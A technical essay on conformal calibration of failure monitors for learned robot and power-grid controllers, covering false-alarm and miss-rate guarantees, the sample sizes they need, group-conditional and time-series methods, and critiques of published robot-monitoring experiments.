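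The false alarm bound was unreliable on the real robots. Xu and colleagues used between 12 and 23 successful runs to set the height of the threshold, but a 5% false alarm limit requires at least 19. With 12, a new successful run has a 1/13 chance, or 7.7%, of exceeding even the highest calibration value. Unfamiliar conditions were a bigger problem. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, the monitor sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successes, when a towel-folding robot started with a crumpled towel and a spatula it had never seen, or when a cleaning robot had a towel of a new colour.

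A bound on false alarms does not limit missed failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The study calibrated a range of scores on the same 19 successful runs per task. At a tolerance of 5%, the threshold for each score was its highest peak across the 19 runs. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 7.5% on 80 new successes, while detection rates ranged from 1.6% to 95.6% on 320 failures.

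The worst and best scores used the same model of how the camera image should change as the robot moves. The worst score measured the model's uncertainty about its own prediction, using a fixed camera, and flagged failures hardly more often than successes. The best score measured how far the real image differed from the model's prediction, using a camera at the robot's wrist. Nobody could have learned from the 19 successful runs which score was better at detecting failures. Even when a flag is calibrated only on successes, failure data is still needed to test whether it detects failures.

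Staged failures are only a partial substitute for natural ones. Huang and colleagues induced 230 of their 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or blurring the image with simulated blood. Their best detector caught 98.7% of these but 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. Calibrating on staged failures would bound how often a detector misses staged failures, and it would probably miss natural ones more often.

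Even so, success-calibrated monitors are common in this field. Two other examples are *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026).

### Bounding both errors at once

An engineer with data from both successes and failures can try to meet both error targets with one threshold. Suppose the successes show that the false-alarm target requires a threshold of at least 3.0, and the failures show that the miss target requires one of at most 3.4. Any threshold from 3.0 to 3.4 meets both. If the miss target instead requires at most 2.6, no threshold meets both, and the engineer needs a better score or looser targets. Conformal calibration on only successes or only failures hides this conflict, because it always returns a threshold but does not control the other error rate.

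*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier robot failure detectors, including the widely used SAFE, and finds that all four bound false alarms but not misses. The paper's own monitor is for robots whose controller turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It uses Learn-then-Test, a procedure that examines many candidate thresholds and keeps those for which the calibration data give strong statistical evidence that both error rates are on target. A failure counts as caught only if the monitor flags it by the time it becomes obvious.

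In the experiment, both targets held in every run where the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for the earlier methods. On tasks outside the calibration data, the false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but the guarantee is still unreliable on new tasks.

### How many flags are true

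When the utility's two error rates were both 10%, only 9 of its 108 flags were correct. If it cuts both rates to 5%, the learned controller will fail on about 16% of flagged days, though an operator who sees a flag might think the chance of failure that day is 95%.

Take 10,000 days with a failure on one day in 100. The monitor flags 95 of the 100 failures. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 good days, which is 495. Of the 590 flags, 95 are correct, or 16.1%. In general, if π is the share of days with a failure, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are true is

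π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*].

Conformal calibration controls *m* or *f* but does not affect π. If an improved controller fails on only one day in 1,000, fewer than 2% of flags are true at the same two error rates, so operators have more reason to ignore the flag as the controller gets better. Flags can seem more reliable on research robots because those robots fail so often. The surgical controller of Huang and colleagues failed in 6 of 20 ordinary attempts to insert a shunt, and at that rate 89% of flags would be true. For half of the utility's flags to be true with the original controller, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

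A low share of true flags is not always a problem. With both error rates at 5%, the utility would see about 18 needless handovers a year and three or four necessary ones. That is acceptable if the fallback is a rule-based controller that wastes a little energy, but probably not if it is an engineer who has to get out of bed.

A higher miss rate can also be acceptable when failures are rare, because the probability that a run fails without a flag is at most ε times the probability of failure. Feldman and colleagues suggest deciding what value of this product is acceptable, then calculating ε from it. If failures occur on one day in 100 and a utility would accept one unflagged failure in 1,000 days, it can tolerate a miss rate of 10%. Calibration then requires nine failures, instead of the 19 needed for a miss rate of 5%.

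## Average guarantees and particular cases

Suppose the utility has recorded 19 failures, sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores and tells its operators that the monitor misses 5% of failures. The theorem supports this figure only as an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the utility could have recorded. Operators might instead take it as the miss rate for the threshold now in use, or for failures in storms. Both of those claims need more recorded failures, and the claim about storms also needs someone to decide in advance that storms matter.

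### The threshold in use

Every threshold has a *true miss rate*, the share of all possible failures that would score below it. Nobody can observe this rate. If the 19 recorded failures happened to have unusually high scores, the threshold is too high, and the monitor will miss more than 5% of failures for as long as the utility uses that threshold.

To find out how often this happens, let *M* be the true miss rate, and give each failure a percentile, meaning the share of all possible failures with a lower score. If scores never tie, the percentile of a random failure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The percentile of the threshold is *M* itself. When the threshold is the lowest of *m* failure scores, *M* is therefore the smallest of *m* random numbers between 0 and 1, and it is above *x* only if all *m* of them are. If the failures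 are independent,

P(*M* > *x*) = (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

When calibration sets contain 19 failures each, the true miss rate averages exactly 5% across sets, but the probability that it is above 5% for a given set is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Half of the sets give a true rate below 3.6%, and one in 20 gives a rate above 14.6%.

If the threshold is instead the *k*-th smallest of the *m* scores, *M* follows a *Beta distribution* with parameters *k* and *m* + 1 − *k*. Its average is *k*/(*m* + 1), the same miss rate as in the ranking argument. *M* is above *x* exactly when fewer than *k* of the *m* failures have percentiles below *x*, so the chance of a bad threshold can be computed as a binomial probability. Vovk (2012) used this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* to work out when a conformal threshold meets a target with a chosen confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Beta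 distribution remains a safe bound when scores tie.

The utility would need 16 years to record the 59 failures required for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. With the 30 failures that Luo and colleagues suggested, there is a 21% chance that the true rate is above 5%. Extra confidence also leads to more false alarms, because the lowest of 59 scores is usually lower than the lowest of 19. On average, the threshold from 59 failures misses only 1.7% of new ones. With 93 failures, the utility could use the second-lowest score at the same confidence, and with 124 the third-lowest.

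Good days are much easier to collect. With 199 good days and a 5% tolerance, the actual false alarm rate lies between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 1,999, it lies between about 4% and 6%.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the same distribution by treating the split method as a version of the tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks developed in the 1940s. The calculation needs the split version of the method and independent draws from one distribution; exchangeability is not enough. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that full conformal prediction cannot give this kind of guarantee without further assumptions. The nearest-neighbour monitor of Feldman and colleagues is a shortcut for the full version, so its users can't apply the Beta calculation to the error states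 they collected.

### How much the extra confidence costs

Luo and colleagues argue that limiting the miss rate to ε requires on the order of 1/ε failures under the conformal guarantee, but on the order of 1/ε² under the standard guarantee in statistical learning, which holds for the threshold in use with a stated confidence. If so, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% would require 5 times as many failures for the conformal guarantee and 25 times as many for the standard one.

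The square comes from one particular tool, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share can stray from the true one. For *m* failures and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, it adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2*m*) to the observed miss rate. Even if the monitor missed none of the recorded failures, the margin alone has to be at most ε, which requires

*m* ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For 5% and 95% confidence, that gives the figure of about 600 failures. But Hoeffding's margin is the same for every true miss rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate of 50%, where observed shares fluctuate most. A rate near 5% fluctuates far less. The exact condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ, which works out at roughly

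*m* ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality asks for 14,979 failures and the exact condition for 299.

Luo and colleagues describe their margin as the tightest possible up to constants. That is correct when the miss rate could take any value, but not for certifying a small one. Vovk had already pointed out that a different inequality gives a smaller margin when ε is small. Both the average guarantee and the high-confidence one therefore need a number of failures that grows like 1/ε. At a miss rate of 1%, 95% confidence takes 299 failures, about three times the 99 needed for the average guarantee. An engineer who also wants the true miss rate to be close to the target, to avoid needless false alarms, needs more failures, but the number still grows like 1/ε for a fixed proportional gap.

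### Kinds of day

Collecting more failures does not help an operator who wants to know how well the monitor works in storms. If storms cause a tenth of the failures, a monitor that misses half of the storm failures and none of the others has an overall miss rate of exactly 5%. In general, the miss rate within a group that makes up a share *p* of the failures can be as high as ε/*p*. The monitor could miss every failure in a group that makes up less than 5% of them.

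Error rates can differ between classes in ordinary data. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages at an error tolerance of 5% and tested it on 1,000 others. The filter returned a set of possible labels for each message, and a set that lacked the true label counted as an error. Over eight runs, the average error rate was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. When he calibrated a separate threshold for each label, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

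Calibrating a flag only on failures is already an example of this technique, because it separates failures from other cases, but it puts all failures in one group. Luo and colleagues suggest that a driver alert whose 5% miss rate holds whether or not it is raining would be very useful, and leave developing one to future work.

### Why no guarantee can cover every exact situation

An operator would most like a miss rate for today's exact temperature, demand and wind speed. In 2012, Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* proved that no useful method can provide one. Their proofs assume that the guarantee must hold for every probability distribution, rest on a finite number of cases, and apply at almost every exact combination of conditions. They also assume that each exact combination has probability zero, as with continuous measurements.

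If the guarantee must hold in each particular case, the method must usually return an infinitely long range when it forecasts a number, such as the lowest voltage. Vovk's result for yes-or-no outcomes applies more directly to failure flags. With a tolerance of 5%, the method must include "failure" among the possible outcomes with a probability of at least 95%, even on safe days. A monitor that raises the flag whenever it cannot rule out failure would therefore raise it almost all the time.

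The proof compares two grids that differ only under conditions the calibration data almost never include. Suppose that on the first grid, the monitor stays silent more than 5% of the time within some range of conditions. Because each exact combination of conditions has probability zero, we can shrink the range until the calibration data almost never include a case from it. The second grid is identical except that the controller always fails within that range. The two grids produce nearly the same calibration data, so the monitor behaves nearly the same way on both. On the second grid, it therefore misses more than 5% of the failures in that range, which breaks the guarantee.

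Monitors can still perform well in particular situations, but a guarantee for each situation requires more than data, such as an assumption that similar conditions carry similar risks. If the distribution is smooth in this sense, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches the right coverage at each point as data accumulate. Situations that recur exactly don't need this assumption. If the grid had only a dozen possible states, the utility could calibrate on each of them.

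In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker guarantee, which is that the error rate is at most 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases, without specifying the groups. A crude way to meet it is to reduce the overall error rate to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous measurements, no distribution-free method can do essentially better on the average length of its prediction ranges.

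Better guarantees are possible when the groups come from a simple family. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. If each group is a ball of similar days in a space of *d* measurements, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. Useful guarantees are possible when the VC dimension is well below the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. When the VC dimension is at least 2*n* + 2, where *n* is the total number of calibration cases, the crude method is again about the best available. With 19 cases, balls reach that threshold at 39 measurements, which is few for a power grid.

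### Separate thresholds for named groups

The most direct remedy, *Mondrian conformal prediction*, is to define the groups in advance and calibrate each on its own cases. The same proof applies within each group, so the method needs no new assumptions. The monitor must be able to identify each day's group before issuing a decision, and the engineer must choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores.

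This requires more data. The table shows how many failures the utility needs in its data for a miss rate of 5%, if failures happen on one day in 100 and storms cause a tenth of them.

| What the 5% describes | Failures needed | Years of records |
|---|---|---|
| All failures, on average over calibration sets | 19 | 5 |
| All failures, for the threshold in use, with 95% confidence | 59 | 16 |
| Storm failures, on average over calibration sets | about 190 | 52 |
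| Every group that causes at least a tenth of failures, on average | 199 | 54 |
| Storm failures, for the threshold in use, with 95% confidence | about 590 | 162 |

Protecting every large group requires only slightly more recorded failures than protecting storms alone. However, it lowers the threshold on all days to the lowest of 199 failure scores, whereas a separate storm threshold affects only storms. The lower threshold probably means many more false alarms in calm weather.

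Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases, but few utilities could collect that many storm failures. With fewer than 19, a 5% target means flagging every storm day. That may be reasonable if storms are rare and the rule-based fallback controller wastes only a little energy. The utility could then switch to that controller whenever a storm is forecast, which requires no data on past storm failures.

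Separate thresholds become awkward when groups overlap. A day can be stormy, unusually cold and part of a weekend, and splitting the records by all three features leaves eight small groups. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead lets the threshold vary with the conditions. In the simplest version, a day's threshold is the sum of adjustments, one for each group that contains the day. The method chooses the adjustments by quantile regression, which fits a threshold that a chosen share α of the scores exceed. To bound false alarms, the regression uses the scores of past good days plus the new day's score, as if it were one more calibration case.

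The guarantee depends on including the new day in the fit. At the best fit, raising any one group's adjustment cannot improve the result, so at most a share α of the days in that group are above their thresholds. If the days are exchangeable, the new day is no more likely than the others in its group to be one of them. Leaving the new day out gives ordinary quantile regression, whose coverage was noticeably too low in the paper's simulations once there was one adjustment for every 10 to 20 cases.

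With *g* groups, *n* calibration cases and a group that contains a share *p* of all cases, the false alarm rate in that group is at most α and, if the scores have a continuous distribution, at least

α − *g*/((*n* + 1)*p*).

Suppose there are five groups, the tolerance is 5%, and one group has a tenth of the good days. With 199 good days in total, the subtracted term for that group is 25 percentage points, so the flag might never go up there, which would satisfy the false alarm bound but catch no failures. With 1,999 good days, the term is 2.5 points, and the group's false alarm rate is between 2.5% and 5%. An engineer can use the same method on failures to limit misses. One failure can then count toward several groups, but each group still needs at least 19 failures.

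Gibbs and colleagues tested a more flexible version on forecasts of violent crime in 1,994 communities, using 650 of them for calibration and a target coverage of 90%. Over 200 random splits, it met the target when they gave more weight to communities with a larger share of each of four racial groups. Ordinary split conformal prediction met it only for the unweighted average. Gibbs and colleagues' method can also estimate its coverage error for groups that nobody specified, and these estimates indicated too little coverage for communities with many older residents and too much for those with high incomes.

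*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary in practice, partly because the guarantee is stronger. Users of the method also have to specify in advance which groups or changes matter. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, so it does not describe the thresholds a particular utility gets.

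### One threshold at many sites

Suppose a vendor calibrates a monitor on 19 failures and installs it with the same threshold at 100 similar sites, each of which later has one failure. The expected number of misses is five. If each site had calibrated its own threshold on its own 19 failures, the misses would be independent, and the chance of 15 or more would be about 1 in 7,000. With the shared threshold, the chance is about 6%, because an unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate at every site. Calibrating the shared threshold on 59 failures reduces the chance to less than 1 in 1,000.

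Shared weather is harder to deal with, and giving each site its own threshold does not solve the problem. If one storm causes failures at all 100 sites and the monitor misses half of storm failures, about 50 sites fail without a flag on the same day. In the extreme case, the scores at all sites rise and fall together, so the monitor catches either every failure or none. Each site could still have a miss rate of 5%, but the misses would happen at all 100 sites at once.

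Luo and colleagues argue that most drivers will never have more than one collision, so an individual has little reason to care whether the system's misses are correlated. They concede that a company with a large fleet should find the guarantee less reassuring. A utility with many networks is in the same position. Luo and colleagues consider the correlation unavoidable, because correlated test cases produce correlated misses under any method. That explains the misses in the storm, but not those caused by the shared threshold. In the vendor's case, the failures were independent, and the misses clustered only because every site relied on the same small calibration set.

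They also argue from the Lyft driving data that simultaneous misses are not a practical concern. Over 100 random splits, the variance of the measured miss rate was between 0.00096 and 0.0024, depending on the tolerance, and they conclude that the rates cluster around the tolerance. These variances look small mainly because variance is a squared quantity. At a tolerance of 4%, the variance of 0.0019 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so a measured miss rate of 0% or 8% would be an ordinary result.

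Chance alone would produce about this much spread. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that finite samples affect such a measurement in two ways, because the calibration set determines the true error rate and the test set adds its own random variation. The Lyft experiment had about 50 unsafe cases for calibration, and the test split was the same size. With 50 failures in each, a tolerance of 4% gives a variance of about 0.0015, half from each source.

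The experiment also could not have detected correlated misses. It reshuffled the scenes before every split, so the number of misses depended only on which ranks landed in the calibration set. The spread would have been the same if all the unsafe cases had come from a single rainy afternoon. The variances confirm that the algorithm behaves as the theory predicts on shuffled data, but they are not evidence about the risk in a fleet. A test of fleet risk would keep one threshold fixed and count misses by day, city or weather.

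To guard against simultaneous misses, a utility can calibrate on whole days, treating one day across all its sites as a single case. It collects past days on which at least one site failed and gives each day the lowest score among the failing sites. With 19 such days, it sets the threshold at the lowest of these daily scores. If a new day with failures is exchangeable with those 19, the monitor has a 95% chance of flagging every failing site. The threshold will be lower than one calibrated on single failures, so false alarms will be more frequent, and the utility has to wait for 19 days with failures instead of 19 failures.

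## Time series and whole episodes

Treating a whole day as one case also solves a problem at a single site. The utility's monitor has so far scored each day once, but in practice it would check every hour, because a score computed at dawn can't reflect clouds that arrive at noon. The fallback takes over if any of the 24 checks raises the flag, so the operator needs a false alarm rate for the whole day, which a 5% rate at each check does not determine.

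### Repeated checks

If the 24 hourly checks are independent, a good day passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%, so 71% of good days have at least one false alarm. Real hourly scores usually depend on each other, which changes the figure. If all 24 scores rose and fell together, the daily false alarm rate would be 5%. If alarms at different hours rarely fell on the same day, it could be as high as 100%. Extra checks also make misses less likely, because each one is another chance to catch a failure.

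The simplest remedy is to split the tolerance evenly across the 24 hours. With a tolerance of 5%/24, or about 0.21%, at each hour, at most 5% of good days have a false alarm, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however they depend on each other. But a tolerance that small needs at least 479 good days for calibration, or about 16 months, and each hour's threshold is then the highest of 479 scores. If the hourly scores rise and fall together, the daily false alarm rate could be as low as 0.21%, with thresholds so high that the monitor misses many failures.

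Predictions several steps ahead raise the same problem. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, consider a robot whose learned controller steers it among moving agents such as pedestrians. A model predicts where those agents will be at each of the next few steps, and calibration puts a circle around each predicted position. A second network then adjusts the controller's commands to keep the robot out of the circles. Strawn and colleagues calibrate each circle at a tolerance of δ/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps in the robot's mission, so that all the circles contain the agents' true positions with probability 1 − δ. A mission of 100 steps with an overall tolerance of 5% would need 1,999 calibration runs.

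In simulation, the filter reduced one learned controller's collisions by 80% and a more cautious controller's failures to reach the goal in time by 67%. The guarantee assumes that the robot's movements do not change how the others behave. It covers the circles but not the second network, which learns to avoid them only approximately.

### The day as one case

The alternative needs only 19 good days. For each one, the engineer records the highest of the 24 hourly scores and calibrates on these daily peaks. At a tolerance of 5%, the threshold *q* is the highest of the 19 peaks. A new good day has a false alarm if and only if its peak is above *q*, which has probability 1/20 if the days are exchangeable. This holds however the hourly scores within a day depend on each other. The monitor can compare each hourly score with *q* as it arrives and raise the flag at the first one above it, without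 waiting for the day to end.

The same approach works for missed failures. For each past day with a failure, the engineer takes the highest score up to the last hour when a handover would have helped, and calibrates on those scores.

A monitor can also predict one number for the whole run. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that must not hit either of two buildings. The number is the drone's smallest safety margin over the rest of the flight, which is negative if the drone enters a forbidden zone at any moment. From the current state, the monitor computes an interval that contains this margin with a stated probability. If the whole interval is above zero, the drone can probably continue. Because failures are rare, Cairoli and colleagues also calibrate separately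 on safe and unsafe runs, so that the coverage holds for each kind. Each prediction accounts for all future moments, but a monitor that makes a new one every hour still makes 24 predictions a day.

### A band that follows the score

A single threshold for the whole day is insensitive at hours when the score is normally low. If the score normally peaks at midday, the threshold has to be above those peaks, so a score that is very unusual for the early morning can stay far below it. A threshold that follows the score's normal daily pattern avoids this.

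Suppose the monitor makes four checks a day and the utility tolerates false alarms on 20% of good days. Four calibration days are then enough, since *k* = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4. The average in the first row comes from other good days.

| | Night | Morning | Midday | Evening | Peak | Largest rise above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | | |
| Day A | 1.2 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
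| Day B | 0.8 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Day C | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Day D | 0.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| New day | 1.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

The constant threshold is the highest peak, 7.0, and the new day stays below it. For the band, each day's single score is its largest rise above the average. The highest of these is 1.2, and adding it to the averages gives thresholds of 2.2, 4.2, 7.2 and 5.2. The new day's morning score of 4.6 is above 4.2, so the monitor raises the flag. Both rules have the same 20% false alarm rate. The band is slightly less sensitive at midday, where a score of 7.1 would exceed the constant threshold but not the band's.

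Calibrating each check separately instead, using the highest of the four scores in each column, gives limits of 1.4, 3.8, 7.0 and 5.2. A good day then has a 20% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the checks are independent, 59% of good days have at least one false alarm, even though the band looks slightly better.

Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, worked out the general version for curves. Let *y*(*t*) be the score at time *t*, *g*(*t*) the expected course and *s*(*t*) a scale that says how much the score normally varies at that time. The whole curve gets the single score

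*R* = max over *t* of |*y*(*t*) − *g*(*t*)| / *s*(*t*).

Calibrating *R* in the usual way gives a number *q*. The band runs from *g*(*t*) − *q s*(*t*) to *g*(*t*) + *q s*(*t*), and a failure flag needs only the upper edge. A new curve stays inside the band at every moment exactly when its *R* is at most *q*, so the ordinary guarantee covers the whole curve.

The scale makes the band wider where the score varies more. If the normal variation in the example is 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6, the largest scaled rise is 1.2/0.6 = 2.0, on the evening of day C, and the thresholds become 1.8, 4.0, 8.0 and 5.2. Both *g* and *s* have to come from days outside the calibration set, or the calibration scores and the new score will not be exchangeable.

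Diquigiovanni and colleagues warn that a band made by joining intervals calibrated separately at each moment can contain whole curves far less often than intended. In one of their simulations, a band calibrated to contain 90% of whole curves contained about 98% of them at any single moment.

### Constant thresholds and bands on robots

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares all three kinds of threshold. Its monitor, FIPER, is for robots that learned from human demonstrations and plan a short sequence of movements at a time. FIPER uses two scores, the first of which measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on images from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which grows when images are unlike the training images.

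The second score measures the uncertainty in the controller's plans. The controller can produce a different plan each time it receives the same image, so FIPER draws between 30 and 256 plans and sorts the planned positions into small cells of space. At each step of the plan, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all cells, where *p* is the share of plans in a cell. The score is the total entropy over all steps. Measuring how far apart the plans are would be misleading, because a robot may be able to grasp an object equally well from the side or from above. At a single step, plans divided evenly between two cells have an entropy of 1 however far apart the cells are, while plans spread evenly over 16 cells have an entropy of 4.

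FIPER sums each of its two scores over a window of recent steps and raises the flag only when both sums are above their thresholds. The combined flag can't have more false alarms than either score alone, so each threshold can use the full false-alarm tolerance. If either score alone could raise the flag, the tolerance would need to be split between them.

Calibration used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place. For two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table, it used 10. Testing used 1,500 simulated runs and 40 real ones. Conditions such as block size or the chair's starting position differed from normal in 1,050 of the simulated runs and all of the real ones. The results below are averages over the five tasks and over tolerances from 1% to 10%. Flag times are given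 as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes not flagged | Time of flag | Within the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% | Yes |
| Band | 72% | 84% | 47% | Yes |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% | No |

The paper's main results use the separate thresholds because its preferred measure gives more credit for early flags. But the separate thresholds and the band have the same balanced accuracy, 78%. The separate thresholds catch more failures, and catch them sooner, mostly because they are lower, and they raise false alarms on 35% of successful runs, compared with 16% for the band. An engineer who would accept a 35% false alarm rate could calibrate a band at that tolerance and keep the guarantee. The experiment only tested tolerances up to 10%, so it is unclear how many failures such a band would catch, or how early.

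FIPER's 78% is well above the 69% reached by a score from FAIL-Detect, the best of the four earlier methods in the comparison. FIPER's results ranged from 66% on block sorting to 96% on the chair task, which had only 20 test runs. For every method, the results use the kind of threshold and the window length that worked best on the test tasks. This is reasonably fair to the competing methods, but it required test runs with known failures, so someone with only successful runs, the situation FIPER is meant for, could not have made the same choice.

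The constant threshold and the band also missed their target, flagging 13% and 16% of successful runs when the average tolerance was 5.5%. The paper explains that the guarantee covers only normal conditions and most of the tests changed them. That is probably the main reason, but there were others. The same successful runs were used to train the image score and calibrate the thresholds, which the paper acknowledges the theorem does not allow. And 10 runs are too few for any tolerance below 9.1%, which rules out nine of the ten tolerances on the real tasks. A band needs even more runs, because some must be used to compute the average.

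Any threshold that changes over time also assumes that successful runs follow a similar schedule. A robot that needs a second attempt to grasp an object reaches every later step late, so its scores may look abnormal for that moment even though it will succeed. This should matter less for a utility, whose days all follow the same schedule.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the same kind of band with scores based on the positions of objects. The simpler of their two scores compares each object's path with the nearest path in a set of expert demonstrations, and adds a penalty if the objects move differently relative to each other than they did in the demonstrations. It can detect a cup in the wrong place even when the robot's movements look normal. The other score is the error of a neural network that predicts where the objects will go next.

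They kept the data separate, using half of the demonstrations for the score and half for the band, with different runs for the band's average and its width. But they set the width without the *n* + 1 correction, so they call the resulting error level approximate. With 25 runs for the width and a tolerance of 5%, a new good run would have a 7.7% chance of leaving the band, compared with 3.8% if they had used the correction.

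Rolland and colleagues also found that a tolerance of 5% led to flags on 0.2% to 3% of failure-free steps, and a tolerance of 99% to flags on 10% to 15%. They conclude that the stated level does not match results in practice. However, the tolerance refers to the share of good runs with a flag at any point, and they counted steps, so one can't tell from their figures whether the band was working as intended. For example, if 5% of good runs had a flag for a fifth of their length, the band would be working as intended, but only 1% of steps would have a flag.

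Their main results are averages over tolerances of 80% to 95%. On the existing benchmark, the simpler score caught 80% of failure steps and left 88% of other steps unflagged. On their own two tasks, the figures were 75% and 91%. Detection ranged from 55% of failure steps in sorting waste on a conveyor belt to 100% in sorting vegetables. At these tolerances, most good runs may have at least one flag, so the flags would be useless for a system that hands over at the first one. But the simpler score performed best at tolerances of 5% to 15%, while the neural network became competitive only at 85% or more.

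### Processes without episodes

A robot's task ends, but a controller for grid frequency or data-centre cooling runs indefinitely. Engineers can cut its record into blocks and treat each block as a case. How well this works depends on how quickly the correlation between readings decays. Suppose it is multiplied by a constant factor each hour. If the factor is 0.6, readings ten hours apart have a correlation of 0.006, and whole days are nearly independent except where they meet. If the factor is 0.99, readings a day apart still have a correlation of 0.79, which takes ten days to fall to 0.09. Longer blocks, or gaps between them, reduce the dependence but leave fewer cases. Cutting a year's 8,760 hourly readings into weeks, for example, gives only 52 cases.

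*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) separates problems with many independent series from problems with a single long one. When there are many series, each can be treated as one case, and the usual guarantee applies. For a single series, the guarantee is only approximate and needs other assumptions, unless the method adjusts its threshold as errors occur, as adaptive conformal inference does.

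The best-known method for a single series is EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals). Xu and Xie designed it for forecasts of quantities such as solar and wind power (*Conformal prediction for time series*, 2020). It works in four steps.

1. Cut the past record into blocks, draw blocks at random with replacement, and train a model on them. Repeat this 20 to 50 times.
2. For each past moment, average the forecasts of the models that did not train on it, and record the error.
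3. Forecast the next value, and use the quantiles of the recorded errors to put an interval around it.
4. When the true value arrives, add its error to the list and drop the oldest. The models stay as they are.

Every past moment supplies both training data and a calibration error, so EnbPI doesn't have to hold data back.

Instead of exchangeability, the theory assumes that the true value is a fixed function of the inputs plus an error, and that the models come close to that function. The errors may depend on each other, but they must be stationary and *strongly mixing*. Strong mixing means that events become nearly independent as the time between them grows.

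Exchangeability does not imply mixing. In the earlier example of a year made calm or stormy by a coin toss, the days are exchangeable but not mixing, because a storm in January is still evidence about December. The alternating demand record isn't mixing either, since the first reading determines all the others.

Xu and Xie give an explicit limit on how far the coverage can be from its target. For *T* past errors that are independent of each other, it is

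12√(ln(16*T*)/*T*) + 4(*L* + 1)(∛(δ²) + δ),

where δ measures how far the models are from the true function and *L* limits how steeply the distribution of the errors can rise. If δ shrinks as data accumulate, the limit goes to zero. For mixing errors, the first term shrinks more slowly, roughly with the cube root of *T* instead of the square root, so that halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

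The formula is of no practical use for setting an error rate. With 1,000 past errors and a perfect model, it allows a deviation of 118 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 950,000 errors, or 109 years of hourly data. Xu and Xie describe the formula as a worst case, and in three simulated tests with up to 1,000 training points, coverage stayed close to their 95% target. One of these tests used a neural network and errors whose correlation fell by a factor of 0.6 at each step. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the method as giving up the finite-sample guarantee in return for wider use on dependent data.

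The limit applies to coverage in each situation as well as on average. It assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever the inputs and that the model is nearly right, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman. The limit doesn't apply to a failure flag calibrated with a poor score.

Xu and Xie note that their results also cover the split method, with *T* as the number of calibration cases. So a utility whose days are stationary but mildly dependent can expect a split conformal threshold to be about right if it has many calibration days. But the results apply to one prediction at a time, so using 24 hourly intervals, each with 95% coverage, brings back the problem of repeated checks. Applying the results to the series of daily peaks would make more sense.

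Dependence between errors can still make a threshold wrong in the short run. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) points out that EnbPI reaches its target only if the quantiles of the stored errors converge to those of the next error. If large errors tend to follow each other, a threshold based on a long record of mostly small errors is too low during a run of large ones, even if it is right on average.

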